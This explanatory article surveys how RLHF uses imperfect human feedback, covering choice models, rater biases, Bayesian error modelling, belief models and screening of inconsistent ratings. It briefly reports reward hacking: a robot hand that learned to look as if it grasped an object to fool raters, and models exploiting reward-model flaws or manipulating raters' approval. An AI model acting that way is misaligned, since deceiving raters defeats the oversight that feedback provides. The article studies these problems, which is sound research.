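# Using imperfect human feedback to align AI: modelling human error, and whether to keep humans in the loop

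## What human feedback is and how it goes wrong

Human feedback is any ranking, rating, correction or instruction from a person that an AI system learns from or acts on. Developers rely on it because nobody can write a formula for what makes an answer helpful or a robot's behaviour acceptable, while most people can look at two attempts and pick the better one. But people misspeak, overlook things, change their minds and answer questions they have no view on. Tiffany Horter argues in *Why We Need Fallible Humans in AI Alignment*, an article for Oxford's computer science department, that "even mistaken human feedback provides useful signals" about what people want, as long as the system interpreting it accounts for common human biases. On this view, throwing out bad feedback wastes information, and ignoring people altogether risks systems that act in ways nobody intended.

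How far the claim holds depends on what training does with a mistaken answer, and on what sort of mistake it is.

### From rankings to a trained model

The best-known way of training on such feedback is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) traces the roots of RLHF to revealed preference theory, in which economists infer people's goals from their behaviour. For chatbots, the process usually starts with a language model already trained to predict text and to imitate answers written by people.

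In the first step, raters compare outputs. In a real example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a person asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma, another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a current source, and the person preferred the second answer. Raters often mark how strongly they prefer one answer, though developers commonly reduce this to a choice of A or B before training. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, notes that the preferred answer only has to be judged better than the other one shown, and both may be wrong. If several people rated the same pair, developers also have to merge their answers, for instance by majority vote. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) treats this merging as a separate step.

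Next, developers train a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an output. They take a pretrained language model, replace its final layer with one that produces a single number, and train the whole network until preferred answers tend to score above rejected ones.

In the last step, the AI model is trained by producing answers, which the reward model scores, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because a model trained heavily to score well may exploit flaws in the reward model instead of improving. The reward model stands in for the raters in this step, so any mistakes it learned from them shape the AI model's behaviour.

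Fitting a reward model requires an error model: an assumption, in the form of probabilities, about how a person's real preference turns into the answer given. The standard choice rule is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−beta (rA − rB)))

where rA and rB are the rewards, meaning how good each output is by the rater's own lights, and beta, the rationality parameter, sets how reliably the rater picks the better one. Take a reward gap of 1. With beta at 0 the rater picks the better output 50% of the time, a coin toss; with beta at 1, 73% of the time; with beta at 3, 95%. A wider gap has the same effect as a higher beta, so the rule predicts many errors on close calls and few on lopsided ones. The two enter only as a product, which means that rankings of a single pair cannot distinguish a careful rater facing two similar outputs from a careless rater facing two very different ones. Many developers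 simply set beta to 1.

Fitting a reward model uses the rule in reverse, to infer rewards from people's choices. If 73% of raters prefer A, then with beta at 1 the best-fitting reward for A is one point above the reward for B. The 27% who chose B are useful because their share determines the size of the gap. If everyone had chosen A, the best-fitting gap would be infinite. A modest version of Horter's claim is therefore already part of ordinary RLHF, but it holds only if people err in the way the rule assumes. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) objects that a fixed beta treats all error as uniform noise, although much human error is biased in a particular direction.

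### The kinds of error

The simplest mistake is a slip. In Horter's example, a person asks for the blue mug but means the green one. Raters can easily slip when deadlines are short, their attention fades, or they are paid per item, which rewards speed (Casper et al.).

A person can also choose sensibly based on a false belief. Someone who unknowingly pours spoiled milk on cereal does not want sour cereal. Casper and colleagues describe a similar case in RLHF, in which raters watched flat images of a robotic hand. They wanted it to grasp an object, but it learned to move into their line of sight to the object, which looked the same to them as reaching for it.

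Either the person giving feedback or the AI receiving it may lack information. Someone who asks a friend to book a restaurant may forget to mention that one guest uses a wheelchair, and a rater comparing two summaries may not know some detail of the original text. Giving raters the information and more time does not always help. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people checking AI-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time.

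Cognitive biases are harder to deal with because they push many people toward the same wrong answer. The classic demonstration is the Linda problem, from *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983). Tversky and Kahneman described Linda to 142 undergraduates as an outspoken former philosophy student with a deep concern for social justice, then asked which was more probable: that she is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, yet 85% chose it. They apparently judged by how well each option matched the description. When students rated each statement separately, 82% of those without statistical training made the error, compared with 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses.

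One objection is that people may hear "bank teller" in this setting as "bank teller and not a feminist", in which case their ranking breaks no rule. Tversky and Kahneman tried the wording "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57% still rated the combination as likelier, so the objection probably explains only some of the answers. The conditions of the test matter at least as much. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, reran the original question and found that 58% of students erred when working alone for a flat fee. The error rate was 33% when the right answer earned $4, and 10% when students with the same incentive could discuss the question in groups of three. An error model that assumes the same rate of bias for everybody will be wrong about many people.

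Comparisons of AI outputs have biases of their own. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, notes that people tend to find longer answers more helpful and to prefer fluent answers even when they are wrong. Lambert adds that an answer's formatting and opening words can sway the choice disproportionately.

People also contradict themselves. A diner may choose the fish over the lamb, then give the lamb the higher mark when scoring the dishes separately. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants judge 75 pairs of chatbot answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They gave the same preference 51 times (68%). Agreement was 73.9% when the first preference was strong and 58.6% when it was slight. Ten people is a small sample, and some of the changes may have been to "about the same" rather than reversals. Still, the choice rule predicts this pattern,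 with more changes on close calls. If each judgement were an independent draw, 68% agreement would mean that raters pick the answer they favour about 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68).

People sometimes give answers without having a preference. When a pollster asks a shopper about an obscure tax bill, the shopper may say "in favour" out of politeness. Survey researchers call this a non-attitude, and Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that rating tasks produce such answers too. If people without a view choose at random, their choices look the same as those of people who find the two outputs equally good.

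People can also disagree without either being wrong. One user wants a detailed answer and another finds it wordy. A majority vote treats the minority's preference as noise.

### Why more raters do not always help

For training, the source of a mistake often matters less than whether different people err in the same direction. Systematic errors, which share a direction, don't average out over many answers the way random errors do.

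Suppose 1,000 raters compare two outputs, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. About 700 will pick the better output, give or take 15 or so, and the chance that most of them get it wrong is far below one in a trillion. With three such raters, the majority is right 78% of the time, and with eleven it is right 92% of the time. The general result goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. If voters judge independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows (*Jury Theorems*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021).

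Suppose instead that 70% of all potential raters share a bias toward the worse output, perhaps because it is longer. In a panel of 1,000, about 700 will vote for it, so the majority will almost surely be wrong. A panel of 10,000 is even more likely to be wrong. Under the choice rule with beta at 1, a 70–30 split gives the worse output a reward about 0.85 points higher than the better one. A different positive beta would change the size of that gap but not which output scores higher. To correct the error, a developer needs evidence besides the votes on that pair, such as a set of questions with known answers or a tested theory of the bias.

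The Linda results fit this picture. When 85% of people err, a poll returns the wrong answer no matter how many people it includes. Paying respondents can correct this. Charness and colleagues found an error rate of 33% with a $4 reward, and at that rate a large enough poll returns the right answer.

Independence among raters is also hard to achieve. Raters who never meet can still make correlated errors if something affects them all, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives shared evidence, shared concepts, heat and noise as examples. RLHF raters typically share written instructions, a screen layout and an employer. Casper and colleagues note that raters looking for text that satisfies certain constraints can come to prefer evasive answers with little substance. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes that working conditions in the annotation industry may bias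 many raters' choices at once. So far this is a plausible hypothesis with a plan for testing it.

### What the mistakes are mistakes about

An answer can be mistaken only relative to some standard. For the Linda problem, the standard is probability theory. For most of what raters judge, such as whether a reply is too blunt, the usual standard is the person's underlying preference, which is what they would pick with full information and no slip or bias. Their expressed preference is what they actually say or pick. Horter and colleagues assume that people have underlying preferences and that bias can hide them. They also acknowledge that letting an AI model decide that someone did not mean what they said risks being paternalistic.

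Researchers disagree about whether underlying preferences exist. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise economists who try to reconstruct what people would have chosen had they reasoned correctly, arguing that this method assumes a perfectly rational agent trapped in a psychological shell inside each person, and that psychology gives no reason to believe in one. *The econ within or the econ above* defends the idea of corrected preferences, arguing that it doesn't require an inner agent if rationality is understood as structural rather than procedural.

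Writers on AI have raised similar doubts. According to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), people form preferences partly through interaction, so an AI system helps produce the preferences it is supposed to discover. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) rejects the broader practice of treating preferences as the foundation of alignment. These doubts don't apply to the mugs example, where the speaker would correct the slip at once. They are more serious when a rater faces a hard moral question for the first time and forms a view on the spot. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that such answers carry some information about what the rater cares about but might change in a different context.

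These problems have drawn four responses. Horter and others would keep the flawed feedback and model its errors, so that the system can infer what the person wanted. Ghafouri and colleagues would screen the feedback first, checking whether raters answer consistently before treating their answers as preferences. Others would have AI models do the rating, and Lambert reports that many newcomers to RLHF already work without new human data, partly because it is expensive and difficult to collect. Still others would keep people in charge even where they err because, as Coyne argues, a representative group of people may have the authority to decide how a system behaves even if they are not the most accurate judges.

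## The case for treating mistakes as evidence

People who want to keep flawed feedback and model its errors rely on Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. For feedback, the rule is

P(preference | feedback) ∝ P(feedback | preference, error model) × P(preference)

The last term is the prior, or how likely the preference seemed before the person answered. The term before it comes from the error model and is the probability that someone with that preference would give this feedback, allowing for slips and biases. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". To get probabilities, the system computes the right-hand side for every candidate preference and rescales the results to sum to 1.

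Under the formula, even mistaken feedback is evidence of what people prefer, as long as they would be more likely to give it if they had one preference than if they had another.

### What a wrong answer is worth

Suppose a rater compares outputs A and B, and the system has no prior reason to favour either. If the rater picks the worse output 10% of the time and picks A, there is a 90% chance that A is better. Now suppose the rater is wrong 75% of the time on questions of this kind, perhaps because the worse answers sound more confident. The rater would pick A 25% of the time if A were better and 75% of the time if B were better. If the rater picks A, the chance that A is better is therefore 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75), or 25%, so the system should favour B.

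Information theory puts a number on how much each answer helps. Finding out for certain which of two equally likely options is better is worth 1 bit. A rater who errs at a known rate e provides 1 − H(e) bits per answer, where H is the binary entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the errors are:

H(e) = −e log2(e) − (1 − e) log2(1 − e)

| Rater's error rate | Bits per answer | Chance that A is better after a pick of A |
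|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 100% |
| 10% | 0.53 | 90% |
| 25% | 0.19 | 75% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 75% | 0.19 | 25% |
| 90% | 0.53 | 10% |
| 100% | 1 | 0% |

A rater who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, because the system can reverse every answer. A rater who is wrong half the time is useless, because the system can't tell which answers to reverse. A system can correct for errors it can predict, so only unpredictable errors destroy information.

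The same arithmetic combines raters of different quality. Suppose a rater with a 10% error rate picks A and a rater with a 75% error rate picks B. A majority vote would be tied. If their errors are independent, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in favour of A, which are 9 to 1 from the first rater and 3 to 1 from the second, who is usually wrong. The combined odds are 27 to 1, or a 96% chance that A is correct.

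Real biases are more complicated, because the error rate usually depends on which option is better. Recall the raters of whom 70% chose a worse output because it was longer. Suppose the developer has learned from test questions that 70% of raters pick the longer answer when it is worse and 95% pick it when it is better. The majority picks the longer answer in both cases, but the developer can tell which answer is better from the size of the majority. Among 1,000 raters, a split near 700–300 means that the longer answer is worse and a split near 950–50 means that it is better, and random variation is too small to confuse the two. Even a single vote is evidence, since one vote for the longer answer raises its chance of being better from 50% to 58%, while one vote for the shorter answer lowers it to 14%.

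If 70% of raters picked the longer answer regardless of quality, the votes would be worthless and no error model could rescue them.

Reversing answers in this way goes further than discounting them. Horter and colleagues lower beta for comparisons that a language model flags as probably biased, so those comparisons count for less. If a rater errs 75% of the time, even setting beta to 0 only ignores their answers, which loses the 0.19 bits of information in each one. But discounting is safer when the direction of the bias is uncertain.

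Rankings are only one kind of feedback that fits into Bayes' rule. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats many sorts of human behaviour as choices from a set of options, some of them unspoken. Praise for a robot, for instance, becomes a choice between what the robot did and what the person expected it to do:

P(praise) = exp(beta × r(done)) / (exp(beta × r(done)) + exp(beta × r(expected)))

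This applies the standard choice rule to a new pair of options. The paper models switching a robot off in the same way, so a system can combine a ranking, a scolding and a shutdown in one calculation.

### Inferring preferences and errors together

A single error rate is a crude description of how people go wrong. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) made an early case for modelling errors in more detail. They give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. An algorithm that treats all departures from rational choice as random noise will infer from the repeated choice that this person likes smoking. It may predict the person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what they value.

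Evans and colleagues modelled two sources of error, false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward d days away is worth 1 / (1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures the person's impatience. If k is 1, the person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's $110 is worth only $55 to them now. If both payments are delayed by 30 days, the person prefers the $110, which is now worth $3.44, to the $100, which is worth $3.23. When the thirtieth day arrives, they change their mind and take the $100.

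The researchers then imagined two people walking through a small town to find lunch. Both prefer a vegetarian cafe to a donut store, at least from a distance. Alice takes the shortest route to the cafe, passes a donut store, and goes in. She is "naive", meaning that she does not foresee the temptation. Beth is "sophisticated", so she foresees it and takes a longer route to avoid the store. Neither path makes sense for someone without this bias. Someone who simply wanted donuts would have gone to another branch closer to Alice's starting point, and someone who simply wanted the cafe would have walked straight there.

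The algorithm considers many candidate people, each with their own preferences, beliefs, impatience, noise level and type (naive, sophisticated or free of discounting). It calculates how likely each candidate would be to take the observed path, then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each one. It infers from Alice's path that she is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, she must prefer the cafe to the donuts, because she set off towards it, but only slightly, because she gave in to the donuts on the way. Her lapse therefore sets both a lower and an upper limit on how strongly she prefers the cafe. If she had walked past the donuts to the cafe, her path would have set only a lower limit.

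Sometimes several explanations fit the same behavior. If the town also has a closed noodle shop, a person on Beth's route may be avoiding donuts, or may be heading for noodles without knowing the shop is closed. The algorithm gives each explanation a probability.

In the most telling case, someone eats donuts on two outings and takes Beth's detour to the cafe on a third. The algorithm infers a 59% probability that this person prefers the cafe, even though they chose donuts more often, because the detour is hard to explain otherwise.

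Evans and colleagues had no real diners to check against, so they asked people to interpret the same paths. When 120 subjects knew that the walker was well informed and had earlier favoured the cafe, they rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's path and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. Other subjects, who knew nothing about the walker, wrote their own explanations and more often mentioned false beliefs or simple preferences. The algorithm's top three explanations matched theirs. Given the three outings, 54% of the judgements from 50 subjects favoured the cafe, close to the algorithm's 59%, but the margin of error was 7 points, so subjects may have been evenly split. The comparison shows only that the algorithm's conclusions somewhat resemble those of human onlookers, who could also be wrong. Evans and colleagues listed finding a better standard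 than human judgement as a priority for later work.

In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested how well people could infer an agent's goal when the researchers knew the true one. They animated an agent looking for one of three gems in a maze with locked doors, and paid participants according to the probability they gave to the agent's true goal. In one animation, the agent wants the red gem, which lies behind two doors. It uses a key on the first door without collecting the keys it will need later, and gets stuck. Participants recognised the red gem as the goal as soon as the first door opened, although they could see that the agent would never reach it. A model based on the standard choice rule instead lowered the probability of the red gem and raised that of the yellow one, the only gem the agent could still reach without a key.

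The mistake was good evidence because only someone who wanted the red gem would waste a key on that door. When the researchers' model allowed for short-sighted planning and accidental steps, its answers correlated with participants' answers at 0.87 across 16 animations, slightly worse than simpler models that allowed only for accidental steps. People routinely make this kind of inference. In a second experiment, agents spelled words with lettered blocks, and participants who saw "paer" knew at once that the agent meant "pear". Alanqary and colleagues also cite research in which 18-month-old infants seemed to allow for an adult's errors when working out how to help.

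A person can also plan well but misunderstand how the world works, as drivers do when they skid on ice. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, proposed learning such misunderstandings from tasks whose goal the system already knows. The system finds the beliefs under which the person's actions would have made sense, then uses those beliefs to work out what the person intends on new tasks. It can also help by taking the action that will have the effect the person expected. The system needs several known tasks with different goals, because if it has seen the person pursue only one goal, it can explain any action by supposing that the person thinks every action leads there. In a study with 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the inferred beliefs explained the players' actions better than the game's real physics did, and the researchers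 used them to assist the players.

Recent work extends the approach to memory and attention. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) gives the example of someone who looks for a misplaced phone in several unlikely places, which looks irrational but may be reasonable if they have forgotten where they last used it. In a simulated maze, the paper's method needed fewer than 100 steps to estimate how quickly a user forgets. An assistant with this estimate could offer a small reminder to one user and direct instructions to another. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) estimated what AI drivers pay attention to in traffic scenes recorded on real roads. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) applied joint inference to the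 choices of language models, which improved predictions. None of the three studies tested the inference on people. In the maze, the method was also given the right model of forgetting and only had to estimate its strength, which is easier than discovering how a person errs.

### When a bias reveals more than rationality would

An error model can do more than limit the damage from human mistakes. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that if the system knows a person's bias, the biased person can reveal more about what they want than a perfectly rational person would.

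Chan and colleagues used simulated people, because experimenters cannot assign a bias to a volunteer or look up their true preferences. A rational planner values each situation as the expected reward of the best available action plus the discounted value of what follows. The researchers changed one part of this calculation at a time.

| Bias | What the simulated person does |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann noise | Picks better actions more often, but not always |
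| Illusion of control | Misjudges how random the results of an action are |
| Optimism or pessimism | Overestimates the chance of good results, or of bad ones |
| Prospect bias | Weighs losses and gains differently |
| Extremal | Cares about the best moment instead of the total |
| Myopic discounting | Gives later rewards too little weight |
| Myopic planning | Ignores everything beyond a few steps |
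| Hyperbolic discounting | Discounts steeply at first and gently later |

In 20 small random environments, a system given an exact model of the person's bias used Bayes' rule to infer, from up to 30 steps of behaviour, which of 64 possible rewards the person had. With enough data, every bias except prospect bias led to better inferences than rational behaviour did for at least one strength of the bias, and optimism did best. Many strengths made inference worse, especially the extreme ones, and the main comparison used each bias at its most helpful strength. The experiment therefore shows that a known bias can improve inference, but not how often it does.

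A second environment illustrates the reason. A person walks on slippery ice, where 20% of steps go sideways. Falling into a hole loses 10 points, and two goals are worth up to 4 points each. On certain squares beside a hole, a rational person steps away from the hole whichever goal is worth more, because a slip would lose too many points, so someone watching learns nothing about the goals. An optimist on the same square underestimates the danger and heads straight for the larger reward, whether that is up or down. A system that models the optimism can infer from that one step which goal the person prefers.

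Behaviour can reveal a preference only if people with other preferences would have behaved differently. Rational behaviour often doesn't meet this condition, because the same cautious action can be best for many different goals.

Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation, where a driver wants to change lanes while keeping up speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars however much they cared about speed. Drivers who planned three or five steps ahead did the same if they cared little about speed, but otherwise tried to overtake by going off the road. When the driver could have any one of four attitudes to speed, watching a three-step driver removed about half of the system's uncertainty about which it was, while watching a seven-step driver removed less than 1%.

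They also proved a general version using mutual information, which measures how much a person's behaviour reduces uncertainty about their reward. For example, a person might choose between an option worth some positive whole number and an option worth nothing. A rational person always takes the first, whether it is worth 1 or 100, so the mutual information is zero. A person who follows the standard choice rule with beta at 1 takes it 73% of the time if it is worth 1, 88% if it is worth 2 and 95% if it is worth 3. Each value gives a different percentage, so the value can be inferred from how often the person takes the first option. Minority votes in RLHF are useful for the same reason.

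The proof assumes that the system knows the exact percentages, but learning them can take a great deal of data. If the first option is worth 9 to someone, they will pick the other about once in 8,100 choices, compared with about once in 22,000 if it is worth 10. For large rewards, the extra information exists in principle but is nearly impossible to collect.

Laidlaw (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, proved that people's preferences are easier to identify when their decisions are more uncertain. For example, borderline cases reveal how a doctor weighs a missed illness against an unnecessary treatment. If tests always gave a clear answer, almost any doctor would treat the sick and send the healthy home, however they weighed the two errors. Laidlaw also proved that uncertain decisions can reveal a person's exact preferences even if the person doesn't decide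 optimally.

Chan and colleagues argue that copying a rational person is not enough when a robot faces a new environment or has a different body, because it then has to know what the person was trying to achieve. They even suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. This makes sense only where mistakes do little harm, because an optimist, though informative, also falls into more holes. The robot also needs the right model of the person's errors. In the same simulations, a wrong model did far more harm than any of the biases.

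### Crediting praise to what the rater believed

The robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object is a harder case, because the raters chose sensibly based on a mistaken view of what had happened. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the developers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help raters judge depth. This solution depended on somebody noticing that the grasp was an illusion and finding a better way to show the scene. As AI systems take on work that people cannot fully check, developers may be unable to do either.

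*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes keeping the mistaken praise and treating it as praise for what the rater believed had happened. If the rater gave praise because they thought the hand had grasped the ball, the system should infer that they want the ball grasped, and reward real grasps from then on. This requires a belief model, which describes what the rater believes is happening in each observation.

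Lang and Forré assume that people judge behaviour by its features, such as whether a hand is holding a ball. Write r1, r2 and so on for how much the rater values each feature, b1, b2 and so on for how much of it the rater believes is present, and a1, a2 and so on for how much is really there. Then

rating given = b1 r1 + b2 r2 + … + bn rn

true value = a1 r1 + a2 r2 + … + an rn

The system knows the ratings and the belief model. It solves the first equation for the rater's values, then puts them into the second.

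In one of their examples, a child rates four stories, and the system knows which features matter to children.

| Story | What the child notices | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rule-breaking (1), moral lessons (1) | −3 |
| 2 | Non-linear storytelling (1), moral lessons (1) | 1 |
| 3 | Scariness (1), moral lessons (1) | 0 |
| 4 | Non-linear storytelling (3), moral lessons (2) | 4 |

Subtracting twice the second rating from the fourth shows that non-linear storytelling is worth 2. Moral lessons must then be worth −1, rule-breaking −2 and scariness 1. The system can now predict how much the child would enjoy any other story made of these features.

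Another of their examples shows when the method fails. Suppose a rater checking computer programs gives one 2 points, all for being valid, and overlooks a security hole in it. If the rater never notices a hole in any program, the ratings are consistent with any value for security holes, including a positive one, so the system may learn to reward them. But if the rater notices a hole in another valid program and gives that program −3, the system can work out that a hole lowers a program's value by 5 points. It can then correct the first program's value from 2 to −3, even though the rater never corrects the rating.

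Lang and Forré prove a general condition under which this works. Each observation has a list of how much of each feature the rater believes is present. The system can fully recover the true value of every possible behaviour if each behaviour's real feature list is a weighted sum of these believed lists. In practice, raters may miss a problem most of the time, as long as they sometimes notice each kind of problem that can occur. The condition is also necessary if the system has no prior information about the rater's values. Such information can make up for missing feedback. For example, if children's liking for scary stories were always the exact opposite of their liking for moral lessons, the system could do without the third story.

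The theorem assumes that the system knows both what really happened and what the rater believed. Lang and Forré point out that a belief model can be trivial. If its only feature is "goodness", knowing how much goodness each behaviour contains already means knowing the answer. A belief model is useful only if it is easier to obtain than the rater's values.

Lang and Forré also prove that the belief model doesn't have to be exact, as long as it can express everything the true one can and meets the recovery condition. They suggest building one from a large AI model, whose internal representations seem to contain many human concepts. Developers would train a simple scoring layer to predict ratings from the AI model's representation of what the rater saw and understood, then apply that layer to its representation of what really happened. If the rater just had a bad view, showing the AI model the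 same view during this training may be enough. If the rater lacked expertise, they consider prompting the AI model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal and did not test it.

Belief models could also remove the reward for deceiving raters. In *What does an imperfect agent want?* (2016), Stuart Armstrong distinguishes systems that treat people's answers as the definition of what they want from systems that treat the answers as evidence of it. The first kind has a direct incentive to manipulate the answers. The second kind has less to gain, because approval won by trickery is weak evidence that people want the behaviour. A robot trained with a correct belief model would get no reward for placing its hand in front of the ball. Armstrong thinks that modelling human irrationality may be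 the best way to establish preferences, but warns that an incentive to manipulate can survive if the system misinterprets that irrationality.

### What the argument takes for granted

All these results depend on the system having, or being able to learn, an accurate model of how people err. A rater who is wrong 10% of the time and one who is wrong 90% of the time each provide 0.53 bits per answer, but only if the system can distinguish them. If it assigns them equal probability, a single answer provides no information. If it assigns 80% probability to the reliable rater, the answer provides 0.17 bits. *Time will tell* (2018), an economics paper, describes the general problem as well known but rarely stated: without assumptions about the noise in people's choices, those choices reveal nothing about their preferences.

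Systems can get this knowledge in several ways. Developers can include questions with known answers, or observe people on tasks with known goals, as Reddy and colleagues did. *Time will tell* uses response times to infer how strongly people prefer one option, since close decisions tend to take longer. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) estimates beta from feedback and finds that the estimate can serve as a rough proxy for many systematic biases. Chan and colleagues argue that learning how people are irrational is probably easier than making them rational.

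Each of these methods has to carry over from cases where developers can check people's errors to cases where they cannot. Raters' mistakes on factual questions with a known answer may reveal little about their mistakes on a long legal argument or a moral dilemma. And when developers can observe only people's behaviour, different combinations of values and biases can explain it equally well.

The argument also assumes there is a stable preference to recover. Contradictory answers do not by themselves disprove this. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) treats a person's choices and valuations as two noisy measurements of the same underlying preference, and works out which patterns of answers a stable preference allows. If both measurements are equally noisy, someone should choose $20 over a concert ticket exactly as often as they would value the ticket at less than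 $20. If one is noisier, the two rates can differ even though the preference never changes. The diner who picks the fish and then gives the lamb a higher mark may therefore have a stable preference but report it unreliably.

Bayes' rule will attribute preferences to people who have none unless the error model allows for such people. A shopper with no view on an unfamiliar tax bill might say "in favour" out of politeness. If every candidate explanation includes a preference, the system will infer one from that answer, and more polite answers of the same kind will make it more confident.

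## The case for screening feedback and asking better questions

Some researchers doubt that every rating reflects a real preference. No later calculation can recover a preference the rater never had, so these researchers focus on how developers collect feedback: what they ask, how they word the questions and whose answers they keep.

### Opinions made up on the spot

Survey research gives reason to doubt that people's answers always reflect real opinions. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that on several issues, people's answers correlated only weakly with their answers to the same question months later. Many seemed to be answering at random. Ghafouri and colleagues, who apply this research to RLHF, add that such answers, called non-attitudes, don't predict what people do and don't fit with their related opinions. When a survey offers "I don't know" as an option, the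 distribution of answers changes a lot.

The psychologist Paul Slovic described a milder problem in 1995, which is that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, using whatever considerations come to mind. This may be true of the diner who chose the fish but scored the lamb higher, and of someone who judges a treatment differently on hearing "90% survival" instead of "10% mortality".

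Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a rater who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. They also concede that people probably have stable preferences when one output is clearly better. They are concerned about judgements of harm, political neutrality or controversial advice, where many raters may never have formed a view.

### Ratings that do not repeat

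Few RLHF data sets include two ratings of the same output by the same person. Ghafouri and colleagues found two that allow some comparison. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful various requests were, from 0 to 100. They called a pair of ratings inconsistent if one person scored two similar items at least 15 points apart, about one standard deviation of the typical shift. By that measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

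However, only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs involved the same reply, so in the others the rater may have liked one reply better. Stronger evidence comes from 44 pairs in which the prompt, the reply and the AI model were all the same. The two scores in these pairs differed by 35 points on average, and the researchers sorted the pairs into four categories.

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | "Hello", answered with a friendly greeting: 10, 50 and 100 |
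| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with a political statement: 63 and 85 |

The 57% is a share of 44 contradictions, not of all ratings, because the researchers left out pairs whose scores matched. They also classified the contradictions themselves, partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like as non-attitudes, which is almost true by definition. A rater who misunderstood the scale could have produced the same scores.

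The findings also support the researchers' main worry less than the headline result suggests. None of the 18 cases involving opinions, values or creative tasks was classed as a non-attitude, meaning an answer with no preference behind it. On this evidence, raters mostly construct preferences when they face hard questions, and non-attitudes concern small talk and simple facts, where a wrong reward does less damage.

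PluriHarms contained three pairs of prompts that a single researcher judged to be the same request in different words. On these pairs, 17% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

On one of these pairs, about reverse-engineering an app, 22% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the differences cancelled out, leaving averages of 48 and 49. On the reactor pair, 24% of raters gave scores that far apart, and the average fell from 80 to 65. The inconsistency on the first pair would have little effect on a reward model trained on many raters, but the model would learn the drop on the second as a real difference in harm.

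Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistent raters' scores are skewed in one direction. They measured each PluriHarms rater's consistency by comparing how much the scores varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they would vary if the same person's ratings were grouped at random. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13 points higher for harm than the less consistent half. The researchers then simulated five-rater panels voting on whether each prompt was harmful, and report that removing the inconsistent raters reversed 18.6% of the verdicts.

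This measure doesn't test whether people would give the same score to the same question twice. It counts someone who scores every privacy question at 80 as consistent, and someone who gives 5 to a harmless privacy question and 95 to a stalker's as inconsistent, though the second person may be the more careful rater. Strict raters may also look consistent because their scores bunch at the top of the scale.

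The 18.6% is uncertain too. An appendix lists 17 flipped verdicts when only the consistent half votes and 11 when only the inconsistent half does. The paper doesn't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%, which may combine them. If so, filtering out the inconsistent half flips about 11% of verdicts. Either way, the filter produces stricter verdicts, but the data don't show that stricter verdicts are better. The researchers didn't train a model on filtered data, and they leave open whether doing so would improve it.

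### Whether a richer error model would be enough

Someone who favours modelling errors could accept all these findings and still argue for a better model, since developers can already fit separate reliability settings for each rater and each item. Ghafouri and colleagues call this the strongest version of the standard view and give two answers. First, the four categories need different treatment, since a developer should drop non-attitudes but fix a confusing task. Second, inconsistent raters tend to be lenient, which a standard noise model handles badly.

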